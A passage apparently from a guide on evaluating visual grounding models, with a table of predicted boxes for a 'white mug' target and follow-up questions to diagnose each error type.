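| 8 | 250, 500, 350, 650 | 0 | 0.11 (blue mug) | Format error (scale) |
| 9 | 600, 400, 780, 560 | 0 | 0 | Format error (axes) |
| 10 | 700, 100, 860, 280 | 0 | 0 | Unexplained |

Box 8 shows why the format check comes first. As first read, it slightly overlaps the blue mug, but read on a scale of 0 to 1,000, it matches the target exactly. However, rereading coordinates gives a wrong answer more chances to match by luck, so the evaluator should accept a new scale or coordinate order only if it improves that model's scores across many items.

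The follow-up question depends on the group. For box 1, the evaluator can mark the blue mug and ask what colour it is. If the model answers "white", it has misjudged the colour. If it answers "blue", it has identified the colour correctly but didn't apply the word "white" in the expression. For boxes 2 and 3, the evaluator can mark the chosen mug and ask which side of the laptop it is on. The model that drew box 4 may have taken the laptop as the target because the expression mentions it. The evaluator can test this by asking what kind of object the expression describes.

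For box 7, true-or-false questions about the two mugs on the left would show whether the model can tell them apart. For boxes 5 and 6, we need to test how well the model draws boxes, for example by marking the target and asking for the box again.

The model could have produced box 10 for almost any reason, so the evaluator should start by numbering all five mugs. If the model gives the target's number, it can identify the mug and probably got the coordinates wrong. If it gives another number, the evaluator can ask about each mug separately. If the model can't describe the target even when it is marked, the evaluator can show it an enlarged view to test whether the mug was too small to see.
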